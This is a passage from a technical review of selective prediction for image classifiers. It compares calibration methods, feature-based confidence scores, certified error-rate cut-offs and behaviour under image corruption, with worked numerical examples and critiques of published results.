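The finding also makes the CIFAR-100 comparison harder to interpret, because self-adaptive training changes the targets and adds an abstain class at the same time. Its small gain can't be attributed to either change alone. MSP can be tested on such a network without retraining, which is worth doing before relying on the abstention output.

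### Binning and vector scaling

More flexible calibration methods can change the ranking of a fixed network, but often for the worse. According to Rabanser and Papernot, experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, show that histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lower failure AUROC. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset:

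$$z_k' = w_k z_k + b_k$$

For ImageNet, vector scaling has 2,000 adjustable numbers, but 5,000 held-out images provide only five per class. If a classifier is 80% accurate on every class, it has a 33% chance of getting all five images of a given class right and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. Vector scaling can fit these chance differences as if they were real differences between classes. It then raises or lowers the confidence of every image in a class together, which makes comparisons between classes unreliable.

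Binning causes problems because it creates ties. If the top bin holds 60% of the images, a system can bring coverage below 60% only by choosing at random among them or by rejecting them all. Rabanser and Papernot advise against both binning and vector scaling for selective prediction. Their closing checklist limits the warning about vector scaling to problems with many classes, which fits the explanation above better than a general warning would.

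Le-Coz and colleagues wanted to make calibration work better with many classes. Many standard methods treat each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, such as whether an image is a fox. With 1,000 classes, only about one image in a thousand is a positive example for each problem. Their approach, Top-versus-All, replaces these with the single problem of whether the classifier's prediction is correct. All the held-out images can then be used together, and far more of them are positive examples.

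When applied to temperature scaling, Top-versus-All chooses T by how well the MSP predicts correctness. In the first section's example, six of the ten held-out photographs showed cats, and the usual fit gave an MSP of 0.66. Top-versus-All ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, and gives T ≈ 2.22 and an MSP of exactly 0.60.

Le-Coz and colleagues report that Top-versus-All significantly improves the calibration of seven standard methods, including temperature scaling, vector scaling and histogram binning. They also add a penalty that limits overfitting in vector scaling, but neither change guarantees a better ranking of predictions by confidence.

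### A score that uses the network's features

Calibration methods and logit-based scores use only the network's outputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also use the features, the numbers that the last layer converts into logits. Their score, Canary, needs no retraining. The description below is for ViT-B/16, which has 768 features.

1. Take the training images that the network labels correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove these directions from every feature list, which leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
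2. Store the residuals by class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one stored for the predicted class.
3. Compare this distance and the MSP with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two percentile scores between 0 and 1, $s_r$ for the residual and $s_m$ for the MSP, where a higher value means the image looks more like a correct prediction.
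4. Combine the two with a weight w, chosen on the validation images:

$$S = w \log s_m + (1 - w) \log s_r$$

Suppose both of photograph P's percentile scores are 0.5, while photograph Q has $s_m$ = 0.6 but $s_r$ = 0.05 because its residual is unusual for its predicted class. Q ranks higher at w = 0.95, as it would by MSP alone, but P ranks higher at w = 0.70. Shin and Kim's fitted weights ranged from 0.95 for networks whose MSP already ranked well to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4.

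The formula as printed needs a minimum value for $s_r$ to work in practice. An image that is farther away than every correctly classified validation image has $s_r$ = 0, so its score is minus infinity whatever its MSP. Under a large distribution shift, many images could be tied at that score.

Shin and Kim motivate the method by pointing out that a small change in the features affects MSP only if it has a component along one direction, so MSP is insensitive to the other 767. But this is true of any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, and it doesn't show that the ignored directions contain anything useful. Shin and Kim accept that only experiments can settle whether they do.

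In their main experiment, they varied three parts of the feature score separately. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images had the largest effect, raising failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points for the feature score alone. When they combined the score with MSP, that advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, so MSP already contains most of the information that the class comparison adds. The class comparison still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. On that set, comparing images with all the training images made the combined score worse than MSP for ViT-B/16.

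### How much Canary improves on MSP

Shin and Kim tested the score mainly on shifted images. Each figure below is an average over 77 test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. SIRC (Residual) is an earlier method that combines the softmax score with the size of the residual, regardless of class.

| Network | Excess AURC: MSP | Excess AURC: SIRC (Residual) | Excess AURC: Canary | Failure AUROC: MSP | Failure AUROC: Canary |
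|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0601 | 0.0578 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0593 | 0.0569 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0831 | 0.0780 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

Canary doesn't change any labels, so a fall in excess AURC equals the fall in selective risk averaged over all coverages. The fall is nearly one percentage point for EfficientNet-B4 but only 0.04 points for ViT-B/16.

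Shin and Kim call the pattern a headroom law, because the gain is larger where MSP ranks clean images less well. To check that architecture isn't the cause, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version with the weaker MSP ranking gained 0.42 points of failure AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. This is suggestive, but different fine-tuning also changes the features and the accuracy, so comparing two networks can't isolate the effect of MSP's ranking quality.

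Canary matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set. The paper's repeated phrase "never worse" is therefore slightly too strong, though the largest drop in failure AUROC was only 0.0002. Canary did worse than MSP in 14 of 75 cases on a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and in 11 of 77 on a larger ViT, again by tiny amounts. The 385 cases aren't independent, since 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same validation images.

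A more serious gap is that the comparison includes 19 other scores but omits the logit margin, p-norm normalisation, and MSP with a temperature tuned for ranking. In the survey of 84 models, every EfficientNet and ConvNeXt gained from one of the logit-based alternatives to MSP, and Canary's advantage is clear on these kinds of network. Some of that advantage might therefore come from the logits alone. Combining Canary's residual score with the best logit-based score would show how much the features add.

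Canary also can't detect every confident mistake. If a misclassified image's features are typical of the wrong class, the distance is small and the score stays high.

### What the alternatives cost

The alternatives to MSP differ more in cost than in how well they rank.

| Alternative | Work before use | Extra work per image | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted for calibration | Fit one number | Almost none | Little change on CIFAR-100 |
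| Vector scaling | Fit two numbers per class | Almost none | Usually worse |
| Self-adaptive training | Retrain the network | Almost none | Slightly better |
| Ensemble of five | Train five networks | Four more network runs | Largest gain on CIFAR-100 |
| Canary | Store features of the training images | About 1.3 million operations | Slightly to clearly better on shifted images |

For ImageNet and ViT-B/16, Canary's stored features take about 0.6 GB. Shin and Kim found that Canary adds about 50 microseconds for a single image on a desktop graphics card, and under 2 microseconds per image in batches. This is far less computation than running four more networks. But Canary requires access to the training images and the network's internal features, so it can't be used with a service that returns only probabilities.

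An ensemble may be worth the extra computation where errors have serious consequences, especially since it can also improve the predicted labels. For a single network, testing the logit-based scores first makes sense because they need only some held-out images. Canary is worth trying if MSP still ranks poorly after that.

### Selecting images to improve calibration

Two other methods reject images to make the confidence values accurate on the images that remain, even if this means accepting more errors. This goal can conflict with ordinary selective prediction, as an invented set of 300 images shows.

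| Images | Confidence | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 typical | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 unusual | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100 hard | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the system can accept 200 images, a cut-off on confidence keeps the typical and unusual ones, which gives 82.5% accuracy and an ECE of 10%. Rejecting the unusual images instead gives 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of zero. A company that acts automatically on every accepted label would prefer the first option. A doctor who weighs a stated risk against the dangers of an operation might prefer the second, because labels given 60% confidence are then correct 60% of the time.

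Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, keep the classifier fixed and train a separate selector to reject images on which the classifier's confidence is unreliable. They train the selector on artificially altered images so that it can handle conditions that weren't in the classifier's training data.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains the selector together with a simple calibration method such as temperature scaling. In the example above, if there were only two classes, a temperature of 2.6 would correct the confidence on the unusual images but lower it on the typical ones from 0.95 to 0.76, so no single temperature suits both groups. Once the selector has rejected the unusual images, the calibration method only has to fit the rest, and here it can leave their confidence unchanged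 (T = 1).

Both methods need labelled data and extra training to build the selector, though running it adds little computation to classifying an image. They optimise calibration, so a low ECE on the accepted images does not show that they catch more errors than MSP. The share-price Model A is perfectly calibrated and would already meet this objective without rejecting anything.

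## Choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

Even if a confidence score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, the ranking doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. With such a ranking, a classifier that is 80% accurate can answer on 80% of images before it makes an error, while one that is 40% accurate can answer on only 40%. Real rankings mix correct and wrong predictions, so finding the right cut-off requires labelled images.

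Choosing the lowest cut-off whose observed selective risk on a held-out set is within the target can still give a true risk above the target, because an error rate measured on a few hundred images varies by chance. For example, if a cut-off has a true selective risk of 6% and accepts 200 held-out images, there is about a 34% chance that 10 or fewer of those predictions are wrong, which would appear to meet a 5% target. Searching over many cut-offs makes such a mistake more likely, because those that happened to have few errors are more likely to be chosen.

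A guarantee therefore needs a safety margin. The user sets a target risk r* and a small failure probability δ, and the procedure must choose a cut-off $\hat\theta$ such that

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\theta) > r^*\bigr) \le \delta$$

where R is the true selective risk. The probability is over the random choice of calibration images, the labelled images used to set the cut-off. With δ = 0.05, the procedure would choose an unsafe cut-off for at most one calibration set in twenty.

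### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose the cut-off is fixed in advance and accepts m calibration images, of which k have wrong labels. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the value of u that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} u^j (1-u)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is u. For example, a cut-off might accept 100 images with 2 errors, an observed rate of 2%. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of 2 or fewer errors would be about 12%, so 5% remains plausible. The chance drops to 5% when u is 6.2%, so the 95% upper bound is 6.2%.

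With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^m = \delta$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/m}$. Certifying a 5% target at 95% confidence requires $0.95^m \le 0.05$, so $m$ must be at least 59.

This calculation covers one cut-off. If someone tests many and keeps the best, each test is another chance for an unsafe cut-off to pass. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, which keeps the chance that any unsafe cut-off passes to at most δ, even when the tests share images. With 315 tests, each is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, and the number of error-free images required rises to 171.

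| Errors among accepted calibration images | Images needed for one cut-off fixed in advance | Images needed for 315 rules tested together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 171 |
| 1 | 93 | 220 |
| 2 | 124 | 263 |

All entries use a 5% target error rate and 95% confidence. Running 315 times as many tests only triples the number of error-free examples required, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

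### Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv combined this bound with a search for the cut-off. Their procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), works with any confidence score.

1. Sort the n calibration images by confidence and use the confidence of the middle image as the first cut-off.
2. Count the errors among the accepted images and compute the upper bound, using a failure probability of δ divided by $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$.
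3. If the bound is below the target, lower the cut-off to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it. Each move halves the remaining range.
4. After $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, return the last cut-off and its bound.

With 25,000 images, the search takes 15 steps. The last bound can be above the target, so the user has to check it.

For ImageNet, they used half of the 50,000 validation images to choose the cut-off and the other half to test it, with MSP as the score and δ = 0.001. They report that a ResNet-50 with a 2% target covered 59.35% of the test images with 1.89% error on the top-5 task, in which a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. On the usual, harder top-1 task, in which only the highest-scoring class counts, the same target gave 25.85% coverage and 1.64% error.

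However, the bounds in their tables look too low for the stated confidence. In the top-5 example, the cut-off accepted about 14,845 calibration images with about 269 errors. With a failure probability of 0.001/15, the formula gives a bound of about 2.27%, but the table gives 2.00%, which would correspond to roughly 95% confidence for a single cut-off. On CIFAR-10, the bound for the 1% target should be about 1.5%, but the table gives 0.99%. The test error was below the printed bound in all 38 rows, so the cut-offs may well have met their targets, but the published counts don't support the claimed 99.9% guarantee.

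The proof also has a gap because it treats each cut-off as fixed, although the search chooses each one based on the errors at earlier ones. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a grid of cut-offs before using any calibration labels and correcting for testing all of them. SGR is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?*, which applies it to identifying molecules.

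### Avoiding the correction

There are two ways to search for a cut-off without dividing δ. The simpler one is to choose the cut-off on one set of labelled images and certify it on another. Only one cut-off then needs testing, but splitting the images leaves fewer for the test.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) describe another method, fixed-sequence testing, in *Learn then Test*. It starts with a strict cut-off and works down a list fixed in advance, testing each cut-off at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. It can return an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. They found that this method certified considerably more cut-offs than Bonferroni did.

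Where the search starts matters, because a very strict cut-off may accept too few images to pass. In the ImageNet example, with a 15% target error rate and 90% confidence, a cut-off must accept at least 15 images to pass even with no errors. The search skipped every cut-off that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images.

The sequence can also stop too early, because selective risk doesn't always rise as the cut-off falls. The ten photographs used earlier are an example. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses the same downward scan for MSP, and explains that simpler methods of controlling risk don't apply because selective risk isn't monotonic.

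### Safe cut-offs that fail the test

The minimum of 59 images is enough only if the classifier gets all of them right, but even a safe cut-off will usually accept some errors. If the cut-off's true risk is 2%, the chance of seeing no errors is 30% among 59 accepted images and only 3% among 171. A real project therefore needs more labels than the minimum.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many accepted images give an 80% chance of certification. With a 10% target risk, 95% confidence and a true risk of 5%, 179 images are needed. If fifty groups, such as types of patient, each need their own certificate and all fifty certificates must hold together, the number rises to 450 per group. If the true risk in those groups is 9%, it rises to 13,407 per group. Certifying more groups adds fairly few images per group, but certifying a classifier that only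 just meets its target takes many more.

### The ShiftGuard experiment

*ShiftGuard*, by Mitra Varun Gogulapati, tests how the choice of score affects certified coverage when labels are scarce. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one random seed, and it misclassified 7.08% of the 10,000 test images. He compared five scores: MSP, entropy, a feature distance, and two logistic regressions, one combining MSP with entropy and the other combining all three. The feature distance measures how far an image's 512 features are from the average for correctly classified images of its predicted class.

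For each of the five scores, he took 21 candidate cut-offs from a separate set of 1,000 images and tested them with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. This gave the 315 rules in the table above, and a single Bonferroni correction covers all of them. For each score and sample size, he kept the rule that accepted the most calibration images among those whose error bound was within the target.

These are the results for a 5% target with 1,000 calibration images.

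| Score | Failure AUROC | Calibration errors / accepted | Certified bound | Test coverage | Observed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 15 / 845 | 4.04% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 15 / 846 | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 11 / 622 | 4.53% | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| MSP + entropy | 0.924 | 15 / 846 | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| All three | 0.881 | 17 / 799 | 4.62% | 80.6% | 2.21% |

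The table contains three kinds of error rate that are easy to mix up. The user chooses the 5% target. For entropy, the certified bound of 4.03% is the highest true risk that is still plausible given the calibration data, after the correction. The observed error rate of 2.05% was measured on one test set and would differ slightly on another, so it would be wrong to claim that this rule guarantees a 2% error rate.

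Much of the gap between 4.03% and 2.05% comes from the correction. For a single cut-off fixed in advance, 15 errors in 846 images would give a bound of about 2.7%. The correction can also reduce coverage. The classifier made 81 errors on the 1,000 calibration images. If accepting every image had been the only rule planned from the start, the bound would be about 9.7%, low enough to certify a 10% target. With 315 rules the bound is about 11.7%, which is above the target, and the best certified entropy rule accepted 94% of the test images.

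Adding the distance made the ranking worse. The 5,000 most trusted test predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-signal score. Failure AUROC fell by 0.042 from the two-signal to the three-signal score (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049, from Gogulapati's resampling of the test images). Yet the three-signal score had a slightly lower ECE as an estimate of the chance of error, 1.9% against 2.6%. The differences among MSP, entropy and their combination were too small to distinguish from chance.

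With only 250 calibration images, neither the distance nor the three-signal score could certify the 5% target at any cut-off. Entropy could, with a rule that accepted 178 calibration images without an error and covered 70.8% of the test images. This involved some luck, because at the rule's test error rate of 0.65%, the chance of no errors in 178 images is only about 31%. A single error would have made the rule fail, since certification would then have required 220 accepted images.

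The experiment used only one seed, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the network were retrained. The three calibration sets overlap, so they aren't separate repetitions. The distance is simple and ignores correlations between features, so its failure is weak evidence about more elaborate feature-based scores such as Canary. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no test of distribution shift. Every image came from the ordinary CIFAR-10 collection, and Gogulapati states that the results are not evidence of shift detection.

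### Calibration images must match future ones

All these guarantees assume that the calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same distribution. Otherwise, the error rate among accepted calibration images may be a poor estimate of the error rate among images accepted in use.

For example, suppose the error rate among accepted images is 2% for sharp photographs and 12% for blurred ones. If a tenth of the accepted calibration images are blurred, the selective risk is 3%, and a large enough sample will certify a 5% target. If blurred photographs later make up half of the accepted images, the risk rises to 7%. The certificate was valid for the original mix of images but doesn't apply to the new one, and more calibration images from the old source wouldn't help.

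The images also need to be independent. Fifty-nine frames from one video may show the same object in nearly the same position, so labelling them all correctly is much weaker evidence of a low error rate than labelling 59 unrelated photographs correctly.

If the mix of images changes in a known way, weighting the calibration images to match the new mix can correct the estimate. In the example, each blurred photograph would count five times as much and each sharp one a little over half as much. An estimate from 1,000 accepted images weighted this way is only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted images. The weighted error count also no longer follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply to it directly.

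*Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind one such certificate. The expected error on any given image must stay the same, and no type of image can become more than a stated number of times as common as in the calibration data. A kind of damage absent from the calibration data breaks the second condition. Rabanser and Papernot also found that rankings fall further short of a perfect order as shifts grow.

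### Why a calibrated probability is not a guarantee

Calibrating the classifier and accepting every prediction with an MSP of at least 0.95 does not guarantee a selective risk of at most 5%. It would if calibration were perfect, but calibration is estimated from a finite sample, and calibration errors can be large near the cut-off even when the ECE is low.

Suppose the top bin in an ECE calculation has 100 images with a confidence of 0.94, all classified correctly, and 100 with a confidence of 0.99, 93 of them classified correctly. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 96.5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But a cut-off of 0.98 accepts only the second group, which has an error rate of 7% instead of the 1% its confidence implies. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can only underestimate the calibration error of a continuous score, and concludes that temperature-scaled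 classifiers are less well calibrated than reported.

More data won't fully solve this without further assumptions. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that, in two-class problems, a calibration guarantee for every possible distribution requires some form of binning, which creates ties in the ranking.

Certifying a cut-off is easier because it concerns only one average, the error rate over all accepted images, which can be estimated directly from a sample. The certificate covers the accepted images only as a group, so a system with a certified error rate of 5% can still accept a photograph whose label has a 40% chance of being wrong.

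## Tests on corrupted and degraded images

A certified cut-off can fail when the images in use differ from the calibration images. Researchers often measure how badly it fails by digitally corrupting ordinary test images and running the same classifier on the original and corrupted versions.

The standard collections are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They apply fixed recipes to the ImageNet validation images and the CIFAR-10 test images. The usual set has 15 kinds of corruption:

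- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- reduced contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 kinds of damage comes in five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged copies of every image. The labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy or confidence comes from the damage.

### Three ways a cut-off can fail

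Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6, and the system accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. The classifier labels 90 of 100 sharp photographs correctly. It gives the higher confidence to 80% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones, so the system accepts 72 right labels and 2 wrong ones. The table compares these results with those for three hypothetical kinds of image damage, each of which cuts accuracy to 50%.

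| Photographs | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Failure AUROC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 72 | 2 | 74% | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 40 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Noise | 30 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Low contrast | 0 | 0 | 0% | none | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Fog increases the number of wrong labels but doesn't change how often right and wrong labels get high confidence, so more wrong labels pass the cut-off. Noise makes confidence worse at ranking right labels above wrong ones, because the higher value now goes to only 60% of right labels and to 40% of wrong ones. Low contrast halves the two confidence values, from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.30, so both fall below the cut-off and the system accepts nothing.

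The three problems also require different repairs. For low contrast, lowering the cut-off to 0.4 gives the same result as in fog. In fog, a stricter cut-off could reduce the risk if the confidence values were more finely graded than in this example. Noisy images require a better confidence score, because the values for right and wrong labels overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them well. Images damaged in real use usually have more than one of these problems.

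### A temperature fitted on clean images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence methods on corrupted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They fitted the temperature on clean validation images and kept it fixed for the corrupted ones.

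Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on clean and mildly damaged images. ECE rose significantly as the damage increased, but temperature scaling still did clearly better than unscaled MSP. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout tended to do better than either, and ensembles did best on heavily damaged images. The ensembles had ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to heavy damage, so the extra size of an ensemble probably doesn't explain its advantage.

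A two-class example shows why a temperature that works on sharp photographs can fail on blurred ones. Suppose every sharp photograph has a gap of 3.3 between its two logits, and 90% of the predicted labels are right. A temperature of 1.5 gives an MSP of 0.90, which matches the accuracy. Blur reduces the gap to 2.1 and the accuracy to 60%. At the same temperature the MSP falls only to 0.80, so the network is overconfident by 20 points. Calibrating the MSP on the blurred photographs would take a temperature of about 5.2, which would give the sharp ones an MSP of 0.65.

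The network in this example becomes less confident as the images get worse, but not by enough. Its temperature of 1.5 helps by lowering the MSP on blurred photographs, which would be 0.89 at T = 1. This fits the finding that temperature scaling helped on damaged images but did not solve the problem.

Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy above various confidence cut-offs on blurred images, and found that ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence. That comparison is relevant to anyone with a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't show how well each method ranks images by confidence, because a method can be more accurate above 0.9 just by giving fewer images a confidence that high.

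The test on handwritten digits shows that results on clean images can be a poor guide for choosing a method. One method, which learns a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of single values, had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits. But on heavily rotated or displaced digits, it had the best Brier score (the squared error of the predicted class probabilities) and made high-confidence errors much less often.

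More recent work on medical images confirms that calibration can fail on damaged images, but how badly depends heavily on the data. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into features for a simple classifier. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a logistic regression on the features of skin photographs, retinal photographs or chest X-rays. They then applied blur, JPEG compression, contrast reduction, noise and cropping, each at three severities.

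Damage to the retinal photographs raised ECE by 12.8 percentage points on average and 41.8 in the worst case for the encoder of LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. On skin photographs, ECE rose by 11.3 points for MedGemma and 9.4 for MedSigLIP, although both still separated the diseases well. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 3.8 points.

The AUROC in *CRS-Bench* measures how well the classifier separates one disease from the rest, which is different from failure AUROC. Suppose three damaged retinal photographs get disease probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, and only the first patient is ill. The disease AUROC is a perfect 1 because the ill patient has the highest probability. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier wrongly calls the second patient ill with confidence 0.70 and correctly calls the third healthy with confidence 0.60. The failure AUROC is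 therefore 0.5, no better than chance. Lin and colleagues show that a classifier can still separate diseases well on damaged images when its probabilities have become unreliable, but a hospital can't use their AUROC to judge whether a confidence cut-off would still catch mistakes.

### What it takes to restore a ResNet-50's accuracy

Cattelan and Silva tested the ranking more directly by measuring what share of corrupted images a ResNet-50 can keep while matching its accuracy on clean images. The model labels 80.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 58.9% at severity 2 of ImageNet-C. To return to 80.8%, it can keep 52.3% of the corrupted images using MSP, or 58.6% using the normalised maximum logit, the p-norm score described earlier.

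The table converts these results to counts for 1,000 damaged images and adds a perfect ranking for comparison.

| Ranking | Images kept | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 523 | 423 | 100 | 166 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 586 | 473 | 113 | 116 |
| Perfect order | 729 | 589 | 140 | 0 |

With the better score, the system accepts 50 correct labels that MSP would have rejected, without losing accuracy. This is a useful gain from a change of formula, but the system still accepts 143 fewer images than it would with a perfect ranking.

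These coverages assume the right cut-off for the damaged images, and finding it takes labelled examples of them. On clean images, the network reaches 80.8% accuracy without rejecting anything. A system that kept that setting would also accept every damaged image, and its error rate would rise from 19.2% to 41.1%. A better confidence score alone would not prevent this increase.

### Does lower accuracy explain the worse ranking?

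Cattelan and Silva argue from results on six models that selective classification gets worse under distribution shift because accuracy falls. If they are right, image damage makes classification harder but does not separately make the confidence score worse.

NAURC can worsen when accuracy falls even if confidence separates right labels from wrong ones as well as before, because it also depends on the proportion of errors. In the invented example, fog lowers accuracy and leaves failure AUROC at 0.80, but NAURC worsens from 0.34 to 0.40. Noise lowers accuracy by the same amount, yet its NAURC is 0.80. The fall in accuracy therefore can't by itself determine how well confidence ranks predictions. If ranking and accuracy do move together in real networks, that is a property of those networks and kinds of damage.

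A shared cause could also produce the pattern. Blur removes detail that the network needs to choose a label, and the same detail may distinguish reliable predictions from doubtful ones. Accuracy and ranking quality would then fall together without either causing the other.

One could test this explanation by randomly discarding correct predictions on the clean images until accuracy fell to 58.9%. For the ResNet-50, this means discarding about two thirds of its correct predictions. The remaining set would have the accuracy of the damaged images but the confidence pattern of the clean ones. If MSP then needed to reject as many images as it does at severity 2, the fall in accuracy would be enough to explain the rejections. If it needed to reject fewer, the damage must also have made the ranking worse.

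Rabanser and Papernot seem to reach a conflicting conclusion. On CIFAR-10-C, they found that the gap to a perfect ordering grows with the severity of the corruption, and they treat distribution shift as a separate source of error that calls for training methods designed to withstand it. But their gap averages to excess AURC, which is very sensitive to accuracy. In the example, excess AURC rises from 0.03 to 0.14 between sharp photographs and fog, while failure AUROC doesn't change. A growing gap would also follow from Cattelan and Silva's explanation, so the CIFAR-10-C result can't be used to choose between the two accounts.

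Whether their bound needs a separate term for shift also depends partly on which images are used to compute the other terms. If those terms are computed on the damaged images, they already include the effects of the damage. Blur, for example, makes some pictures ambiguous to any observer, which counts as label noise. It also makes the classifier choose worse labels and may disturb the ranking. The shift term is needed only if someone measures the other terms on clean images and then uses them to predict the gap on damaged ones.

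Some evidence suggests that confidence rankings hold up fairly well on average. In Shin and Kim's tests, which used mostly corrupted images, the mean failure AUROC of MSP was close to the clean-image median in the survey of 523 classifiers. However, the two studies used different networks, and an average over many test sets can hide severe failures on a few.

### Clean thresholds on 15 kinds of damage

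Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, show what happens when a threshold chosen on clean images stays fixed. They use conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set includes every class whose softmax value meets the threshold, which is chosen so that 90% of the sets for clean ImageNet images contain the true class. Conformal researchers call this percentage "coverage", but it is called the "hit rate" below to avoid confusion with the share of images a system accepts.

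The set is empty when no class reaches the threshold, that is, when the MSP is below it, so an empty set is equivalent to a rejection. In an example on clean images, the threshold was a softmax value of about 0.034. If the threshold for the corruption test was similar, an empty set means that the network gave each of the thousand classes a probability below 4%.

The first two columns of numbers below come from Octadion and colleagues. The last column is the hit rate divided by the share of non-empty sets.

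| Corruption | Severity | Hit rate | Empty sets | Hit rate among non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 83% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 9.6% | 54.5% | 21% |
| Snow | 5 | 26.2% | 34.9% | 40% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 26.4% | 16.4% | 32% |

Severe loss of contrast comes closest to the third failure. A selective classifier using this threshold on MSP would reject 76% of the images and mislabel at least 78% of the rest, because only 22% of the non-empty sets contain the true class and every non-empty set includes the network's top label. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the predictions above it are already poor.

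A threshold set on clean images would still let through many errors on severely corrupted images, although Octadion and colleagues conclude that it makes the classifier abstain on corrupted images. Under elastic distortion at severity 5, 74% of the sets lack the true class but only 16% are empty, so most of the errors would pass the cut-off. For 11 of the 15 corruptions at severity 5, fewer than half of the non-empty sets contain the true class.

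The same results suggest that the harm a corruption does to accuracy isn't enough to predict how many images an unchanged threshold will reject. Fog, pixelation and zoom blur at severity 5 have similar hit rates, 36% to 37%, and each leaves 26% or 27% of the sets empty. Snow and elastic distortion also have nearly equal hit rates, 26.2% and 26.4%, but the network's confidence responds much more to snow, which produces more than twice as many empty sets. Hit rate is only a rough substitute for accuracy, so the comparison between snow and elastic distortion is suggestive.

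Severity numbers are a poor guide to how much harm a corruption does. Brightness at severity 5 does less harm than contrast at severity 3, so a claim that a system works "up to severity 3" depends on which corruptions it was tested on.

### Two vision-language models in the dark

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models that take an image as input and answer in words, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models classified 100 photographs of food, choosing from four dishes each time. Ferdous applied six kinds of damage, at three severities, meant to resemble faults in phone photographs.

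He compared two confidence scores. The first is the number the model states when asked how sure it is. The second is the average probability the model gave to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the second score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged over those tokens. It is the closest equivalent of the MSP baseline for a model that writes its labels as text.

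These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Approximate number of errors | Failure AUROC: token probability | Failure AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Strongest glare | 87% | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
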